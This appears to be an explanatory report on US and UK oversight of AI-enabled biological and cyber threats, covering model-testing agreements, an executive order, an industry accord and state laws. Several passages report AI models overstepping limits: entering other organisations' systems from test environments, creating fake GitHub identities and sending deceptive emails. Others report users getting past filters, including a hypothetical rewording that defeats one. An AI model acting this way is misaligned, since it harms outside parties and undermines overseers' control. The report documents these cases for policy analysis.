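# Government Oversight of AI-Enabled Biological Threats and AI Attacks on Critical Infrastructure

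## The two threats and the government bodies that deal with them

Governments use agreements, funding rules and laws to try to find out what AI systems can do in the wrong hands and to limit the harm. Most of this effort addresses two threats. AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as power, water, hospitals and banks. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, the current oversight system began in October 2023, but most of it dates from 2026.

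Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model of 2024 would be an ordinary one now. These models are dual-use, meaning that the same skills can help both honest and dishonest users. A model that can find vulnerabilities in its owner's software can also find them in other people's, and one that can explain a paper on vaccines can also explain a paper on pathogens.

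### Biological threats

Two kinds of AI are relevant to biology. General chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain a technique, summarise the literature or suggest why an experiment failed, all in plain language. Biological design tools are specialised models that propose proteins, genes or other biological sequences. A drug researcher might give one a target in the body and get back candidate proteins that should bind to it.

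People worry about chatbots mainly because they could give existing knowledge to someone who lacks training, and about design tools because they could help create something new. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, relays a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that AI could design dangerous DNA sequences that current screening tools would miss. The distinction between the two kinds of AI is also becoming less clear. A chatbot can operate a design tool for its user, and some automated laboratories already run experiments with little or no human participation.

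Getting from an idea to a working agent generally involves choosing an agent, obtaining it or the material to make it, producing it, checking that it works and delivering it. A chatbot could offer advice on any of these steps. A design tool helps mostly with the choice, and its output is a sequence on a screen. The Congressional Research Service notes that a laboratory must still turn the design into physical DNA and test it before anyone knows whether it has any practical use. Some policymakers concentrate on the companies that make DNA to order because those companies turn digital designs into physical DNA.

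Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other available help, such as internet search. A chatbot that only repeats what is in a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Uplift also depends on the person's expertise. A novice may gain a good deal from advice that a trained virologist would find obvious, while the virologist may get more out of a design tool that the novice could not use.

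People who evade a company's safeguards do not necessarily intend harm. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported in September 2026 that some users had evaded its biological safeguards. It described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm.

### Threats to critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger a country's security, economy or public health. US policy sorts them into sixteen sectors, including dams, energy, food, transport and financial services. Most companies work in at least one of these sectors, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The term covers some very small operators as well as nuclear plants. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples (*Promoting Advanced Artificial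 Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

Attackers can use AI to attack the ordinary computer systems that hold email, payroll and customer records. A model can search for software flaws, write code to exploit them, or draft a message that tricks an employee into revealing a password. Attacks on these systems can also stop physical services. In May 2021, a ransomware gang locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution.

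Operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines, is harder to reach. Much of it is old, and owners cannot easily stop a plant to update it, but an intruder usually has to get from the office network into the control network and then work out how that particular plant operates. Hackers did this at three Ukrainian electricity companies in December 2015, opening circuit breakers remotely and cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Neither they nor the Colonial gang had today's AI, so the question is how many more people AI would enable to carry out such attacks, and how much faster they would work.

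Attackers can also target AI systems that operators have installed themselves. For example, an attacker could feed false readings to a model that a water company uses to forecast demand, or hide instructions in a letter that a hospital uses a model to sort. US policy will probably increase the number of such systems, because Trump's order tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency, to help operators get security tools. In some cases these will include covered frontier models, the government's label for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

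Some intrusions have occurred during AI testing, with no attacker in the usual sense. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar test incidents.

### Voluntary agreements, conditions on money, and law

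Governments have three ways to act on all this, and road safety offers a familiar example of each.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The agreements are voluntary, so a company faces no legal penalty if it stops complying. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do.

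In November 2026, the White House required scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Because the requirement is a condition of funding, it does not apply to privately funded laboratories. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI wants Congress to close that gap.

Binding law applies whether or not anyone has agreed to it. The American example in biology is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Apart from this program, the Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties.

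These categories overlap. A voluntary commitment can become binding, as when US regulators wrote automatic braking into a rule in 2024. A government can also ask for voluntary cooperation while holding strong powers in reserve, and companies will know this when they decide how to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts Trump's order, which relies on voluntary cooperation, with the same administration's requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking skills.

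### Who can compel what

Most of the bodies in the table below can make requests of AI companies but cannot compel them to comply. Trump's executive order includes this limit in a clause stating that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

| Body | Main work on these threats | What it can compel | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|
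| CAISI | Tests frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Nothing | Access to a model, or a delay in its release |
| CISA | Defends civilian federal networks and advises operators in all sixteen sectors | Civilian federal agencies must follow its binding directives | Repairs by private operators; a rule that will make them report incidents is not yet final |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Its director decides which models are covered frontier models | Security measures on classified and military networks | Submission of a model by its developer |
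| Treasury | Works with banks on cyber defence; leads the clearinghouse for software flaws | Notice of some US investments in foreign AI, and a ban on others | Participation in the clearinghouse |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Writes federal policy on risky biological research and DNA screening | Nothing directly; funding agencies enforce its conditions on grant recipients | Compliance by privately funded laboratories |
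| Director of National Intelligence | Heads the intelligence agencies and chairs the federal AI task force | The intelligence agencies' priorities | Anything from an AI company |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models for the British government | Nothing | Access to a model |

The British institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the UK's science ministry and without statutory powers. The US Commerce Department founded CAISI in 2023, also as an AI Safety Institute, and renamed it in June 2025. CAISI still had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

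Treasury would have looked out of place in such a table at the start of 2026. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, traces the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. About two months later, Trump's order gave Treasury the lead on a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle. Its purpose, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), is to share what AI finds with agencies, infrastructure companies and open-source developers.

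The same order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role, although CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and others objected that model testing belongs in a civilian agency, not the NSA. CISA has firmer legal powers, but Horizon noted in June that the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, now chairs the task force that follows up on a White House accord with six companies on safety controls. The companies' pledges remain voluntary, Stan (2026) reported in December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

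These arrangements focus much more on hacking than on biology. A model's cyber abilities determine whether it is a covered frontier model, and its biological abilities do not count. The November rules on DNA put duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the companies that build design tools. A separate White House policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous experiments on pathogens, but it does not restrict purely computational work unless that work involves a country or other entity of concern. OSTP conceded in that policy that stopping such experiments everywhere would require a new statute (Jones Day, 2026). So CAISI can test a model for biological danger if the developer agrees, but no body in the table can require the test.

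Some officials and analysts expect the balance to shift. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks biology will soon have its own "Mythos moment". Horizon adds that many are sceptical.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is not in the table, has a strong legal tool in the export controls it administers. These controls had centred on chips and the machines that make them, but in June 2026 Commerce used them to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model.

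### From October 2023 to November 2026

American policy changed direction in January 2025, when Trump rescinded President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. But the testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had made in 2024 survived in renegotiated form, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Biden's science office, OSTP, had also made DNA screening a condition of federal life-sciences funding in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). In May 2025 Trump told agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement took eighteen months.

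| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs a broad executive order on AI safety | Congressional Research Service |
| 29 April 2024 | OSTP issues a framework that ties federal life-sciences funding to DNA screening | OSTP |
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI agree to government testing | MeriTalk |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's order | Congressional Research Service |
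| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI join the testing agreements | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| June 2026 | Commerce restricts foreign access to one frontier model | Horizon |
| 14 July 2026 | The White House launches Gold Eagle | Inside Privacy |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Mascellino |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House releases its new DNA screening policy | Congressional Research Service |

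### Five views on what governments should do

Supporters of voluntary cooperation argue that companies will share more with the government if asked than if ordered, and that agreements, unlike statutes, can keep up with the technology. Others want laws that require AI developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a public authority. Advocates of controls on synthetic DNA want safeguards at the step where a design is made into physical DNA, whichever AI model produced the design. People who would help infrastructure defenders first expect attackers to get capable AI eventually, and want hospitals, banks and utilities to fix their systems before then. Some think the strongest models are too dangerous for companies to release at their own discretion, and want the government to decide who may use them.

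One person can hold several of these views. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the voluntary accord in September 2026. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists him and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signers of an open letter for mandatory DNA screening. In June, Anthropic published a proposal that would make frontier developers accountable to a government agency and help society withstand biological and cyber attacks.

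## The case for voluntary cooperation between government and AI companies

The Trump administration would rather make agreements with AI companies than write rules for them, and most large developers have gone along with this. Supporters point to what testing requires, how quickly rules go out of date, competition with China, and how companies behave towards regulators.

Government testers cannot examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access, and even after release, the version that customers use is unsuitable for some tests. If a chatbot refuses a question about growing a pathogen, testers learn that its safeguards work, but not whether it knows the answer. To find out, they need a copy that does not refuse, which the company has to supply. In return, the company can get help from the government. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified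 intelligence, expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing among the federal resources that no company can replicate. A law could order a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to make the company's engineers helpful when a test gives a strange result.

Computing thresholds illustrate the argument that rules age quickly. The last federal threshold applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. These numbers are easy to check, but developers keep learning to do more with less computing, and further training can give a finished model new skills without pushing it over the threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) makes both points, although De Mooy is a critic of Trump's approach. Officials and companies can rewrite a voluntary agreement in weeks. But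 Congress could also let an agency revise a threshold, and De Mooy recommends that kind of authority, so the example is a stronger argument against fixed numbers than against legislation.

Trump's main worry is China. He told reporters he postponed an earlier version of his June order because it "could've been a blocker". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." How much a review slows a company depends on how long it lasts and what the company can do in the meantime. Developers can usually keep training the next model while officials test the current one, so a month of review need not delay research by a month. It does delay sales, and it could also slow research if staff lose access to the model.

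The last argument is that a company may be more willing to tell a testing partner than a regulator about a dangerous flaw in its own model, because a regulator could use the admission as grounds for a fine. Clayton expects AI oversight to develop through discussion, as it did elsewhere, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. His example is the risk models that financial firms developed with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he chaired from 2017 to 2020. The example also supports his opponents' case, because those firms were cooperating with agencies that could inspect their books and punish them.

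Some of the companies regard voluntary cooperation as a step toward legal requirements. OpenAI published its blueprint on the day Trump signed the order, and called for a law that would eventually make CAISI testing compulsory for the most capable models. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a fixed deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

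### From the 2023 pledges to CAISI's agreements

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained safety pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Longterm Wiki's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists safety testing before release among the commitments. The companies were to do this testing themselves, partly with independent experts. The government had no body of its own to do it until it founded the AI Safety Institute that November.

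In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release so that it could test them. Within months, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for biological, hacking and software capabilities.

Many people expected this work to stop under Trump. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the institute, renamed CAISI, was supposed to shift from safety to acceleration. But it kept testing and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its leadership was less stable. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the director's job after four days, and Chris Fall took over.

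Under Fall, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had already renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan, so five developers now had similar arrangements. The agreements provide for tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, according to NIST.

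The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters most for weapons. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, a tester may need to compare it with secret government information, which could not safely be entered into a company's ordinary website. CAISI also draws on the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. Evaluators from these agencies can join a test and send comments through the task force, so an Energy Department physicist can assess an answer that a computer scientist at NIST lacks the expertise to judge.

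CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of advanced models that developers had not released. These evaluations are the best evidence that companies will cooperate without a legal order, but they are weaker evidence that cooperation makes models safer. NIST describes "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements, though its announcement gives no count of the models that companies changed or delayed because of a test.

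### How Britain's agreements compare

The British government obtained its first promises at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the big laboratories had not yet given the UK institute this access. Britain later signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Like the CAISI agreements, these are voluntary, but they are broader because they cover the use of AI in public services as well as work with the AI Security Institute.

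Britain has less to bargain with than the United States because, apart from London-based Google DeepMind, most of the companies whose models the institute wants to test are American. Even so, the institute gets access similar to CAISI's, and in 2026 it published a result that was awkward for everyone involved. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests that July in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safety filters.

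The episode is evidence both for and against voluntary testing. A body that depends on the companies' goodwill published an unflattering finding about two of them, which somewhat eases the concern that partners will go easy on each other. But the testers also failed to contain the models. According to De Mooy, days after Trump signed the June order, his administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

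### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June 2026 added a second route for testing, specific to hacking, and companies helped shape it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory. Some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. By May the scheme had become voluntary. The White House invited chief executives to a signing, then called it off at the last minute. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had pressed the president overnight to drop it. The May draft would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days, which the June version cut to 30. Gold's *Trump signs executive order asking for access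 to new AI models*, for CNN, reports that many companies had wanted a shorter review because models develop so fast.

Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to build two things. One was a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. The NSA director sets the score above which a model becomes a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The other was a voluntary framework through which developers can do three things:

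- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", under terms that protect the company's secrets;
- choose those partners jointly with the government, so that, for example, the people who defend banks and power companies get the model early.

The 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. In the text printed in the Federal Register, the clause against mandatory licences applies only to "this section". Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to require a permit, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, such as export controls.

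Officials finished the framework by 1 August, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, and briefed companies at the White House three days later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. The administration has kept the document private, so the public knows about it only through people who attended or heard about the briefing. Nolan, relying partly on such sources, reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose parameters the developer does not release, and that developers should submit nearly launch-ready versions.

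Suppose a company called Larch has trained a closed model, Larch 4, that its engineers find alarmingly good at breaking into computers. The table follows the model through the process. Some steps come from the order, some from press reports about the framework, and the rest are invented to fill the gaps.

| Day | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before handover | Larch asks whether Larch 4 is a covered frontier model, and officials run the classified benchmark | The order; the timing is invented |
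| Four days before handover | The NSA director decides that the model passes the threshold. Larch learns the result but perhaps not how close it came | The order, under which officials share assessments "as appropriate" |
| Day 1 | Larch hands over a nearly finished version. It goes into a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and Larch's own staff lose some of their access | Press reports |
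| Days 2 to 11 | Testers set the model loose on a copy of the software that a regional bank uses. It finds an unknown flaw and writes a program to exploit it | Invented |
| Day 12 | Testers tell Larch that a simple rewording gets past the filter that should block such requests | Invented |
| Day 18 | Larch sends back a version with a better filter. Nothing in section 3 obliges it to do so | Invented |
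| Day 20 | Larch and the officials settle on the first partners, including the bank's software supplier, a hospital group and a power company | The order, for the joint choice |
| Day 30 | The government's period of access ends | The order |
| Day 31 | The partners receive Larch 4 and start looking for flaws in their own systems | The order |
| Day 60 | Larch releases the model to the public | Larch's decision; the order sets no interval |

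CAISI could test Larch 4 for biological danger during the same weeks, but would do so under its own agreement with Larch, because section 3 covers only hacking.

Suppose that on day 29 the testers find a second way past the filter, but Larch has promised its investors a launch. Under section 3 the officials can ask for more time, and Larch can refuse. De Mooy argues that this part of the scheme is badly underspecified. She cites OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In her view, that case shows that nobody outside knows when such a period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. She would set a maximum period, after which the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why.

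Companies still have reasons to take part. A developer can mention a completed review to a nervous bank or hospital, and early partners may become paying customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The White House accord

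Officials test a model only at particular moments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI), which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026, deals with what companies do the rest of the time. The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

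The signatories committed to "four layers of controls and audits". At Larch, the first layer would be the engineers who monitor Larch 4 during training and use, check what it can do in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure it does not break into other people's systems. A separate internal team would check that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults. An outside auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment. An independent committee of Larch's board would receive reports from all of them and make sure the company acted on the findings. Banks arrange their controls in much the same way, with one team managing a risk, others checking that team's work and the board at the top.

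Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient with the client. Financial auditing has the same problem, but the accord has no equivalent of the public board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

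The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and in principle this might cover breaking a public promise, but nobody has tried it with the accord. The signatories wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*).

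Amodei and Sacks disagreed about how much the accord mattered. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

On 3 December the six companies agreed to a set of deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 minimum standards for those controls should be in place, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make the accord easier to check than the pledges of 2023, because an outsider can ask in January whether a company has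 an auditor. They do not settle how good the auditor must be or what happens if a company misses a deadline.

### The task force that follows it up

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the signing (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Clayton chairs it, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. Trump did not say what powers the group would have.

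The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures.

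The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". This puts biology alongside hacking, which section 3 does not do. According to the White House account, which NDTV carried, a committee will also coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, and the task force will consult civil liberties advocates and consumer groups, among others. New laws and rules did not come up at the meeting.

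The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force in November, separate from Clayton's similarly named group. The task force coordinates the department's investigations and prosecutions involving AI and acts as its contact with Clayton's group, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains.

One proposal would make self-policing more permanent. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a suggestion by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, for a self-regulatory organisation through which industry leaders would set safety and security standards with Clayton's permission. American stockbrokers already have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for its members and fines them. But federal law requires most brokers to join it,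 and the SEC oversees it. Without a law behind it, an AI version would depend on companies choosing to remain members.

### Pressure on firms that are out of favour

Some critics think the scheme is less voluntary than it looks. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware cites Anthropic, which the Pentagon labelled a supply chain risk after a dispute over guardrails in its models on classified military systems. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved when Trump signed the order.

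Pressure can also build without anyone in government meaning harm. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks with wide participation to "harden into de facto standards of care". A standard of care is what a court would expect from a reasonable company in the same business. If Larch's competitors all submit their models and Larch does not, a hospital attacked by someone using Larch 4 could readily argue that Larch was careless. Nolan reports that some makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

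Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". Senator Bernie Sanders makes the opposite complaint, that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it is voluntary. Both could be right, since without published criteria the government might apply the scheme strictly to companies it dislikes and leniently to those it favours.

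Supporters can answer that section 3 explicitly rules out compulsion and that the companies helped write it. Gold reports that Anthropic worked directly with the White House on the order, despite the Pentagon's label. The harshest measures against Anthropic also came from outside the scheme. They include the Pentagon's label and the export control order that, by De Mooy's account, shut down the company's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026. The government would have had the powers behind both even if it had never asked anyone for a voluntary test.

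This answer deals with the clause better than with the pressure. The same facts show a company negotiating with a government that could hurt it by other means, and De Mooy suspects that developers comply because they calculate that resisting would hurt them more. She would keep the cooperation but add public criteria for which models the review covers and who counts as a trusted partner, written reasons for each decision, and an appeal to another government authority. Companies out of favour would gain most from these protections, and officials would lose some of the flexibility they value now. Under the current scheme, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer agreed freely, agreed under pressure, or refused, because neither the companies nor the administration has to reveal who took part.

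## The case for binding duties on AI developers

Supporters of binding duties think that a scheme companies can refuse to join without penalty gives too little protection against a pandemic or a long blackout. The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the danger.

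The main argument for binding duties is that commercial pressure discourages safety checks. A company that spends an extra month checking whether its model helps people grow pathogens bears the full cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to others. A competitor that skips the check reaches the market first. If a law requires both to spend that month, each loses less by being careful. This works only for competitors the law can reach, and an American statute would do little to slow a Chinese laboratory that sells outside the United States.

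Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, are the best-known scientists in favor of binding duties. In 2024 they backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. They called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Many other supporters of binding duties are state legislators from both parties.

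### Anthropic's pause pledge and its proposal for a law

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy does provide for regular risk reports and outside review of them.

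The episode supports the case for legislation, since the company dropped its promise and cited competition as a reason. But the strictest American law then in force would not have prevented it. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish but allows them to change those frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the pledge had been part of such a framework, California could have fined Anthropic for breaking it but not for deleting it.

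In June Anthropic proposed duties for itself and its largest competitors. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted version would publish a review of it. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue.

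Under Anthropic's plan, Larch, the invented company whose testers found a second way past its filter on day 29, would not have to wait for a permit, so its model might still go out on time. If an evaluator then concluded that Larch 4 posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards, a government agency could seek to fine Larch or to ban its next models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict Larch 4 itself. Anthropic offers these powers as options for lawmakers, along with limits on them. For example, the agency might have to go to court for each remedy, and it could not treat a company differently on grounds "unrelated to the model's evaluation record". Anthropic had its own reasons to want that last protection, since it was then fighting the Pentagon's supply chain label.

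The proposal came with a call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, would not let the tester block a release. The other signatories of the White House accord have jointly gone no further than saying that its steps might one day become law.

### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The federal government briefly imposed a binding duty of this kind. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The companies had to describe their training, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and what their safety tests found. The reports had to cover whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, as well as its use in finding software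 flaws and writing programs to exploit them.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. This brought some biological design tools into the system even though they need far less computing power than chatbots.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies about their capacity to support it. Critics thought it a stretch to use a law about wartime production to demand safety results from software companies. The order also depended on the president's continued support. The Commerce Department proposed regular quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Supporters of binding duties therefore want a statute, which a new president could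 not revoke alone.

### California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, California passed a lighter bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger.

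The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For biological weapons, the risk counts if the model gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing one. For cyberattacks, the model must conduct the attack itself with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack in which a model shut down a power grid on its own would clearly meet that condition, but one in which a criminal chose the targets and used a model to write the code might not. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown caused fuel shortages but little physical damage, so a repeat would probably fall below the harm threshold.

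New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The amended text, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), gives enforcement to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The laws differ more on incident reporting, which New York requires within 72 hours and California within 15 days.

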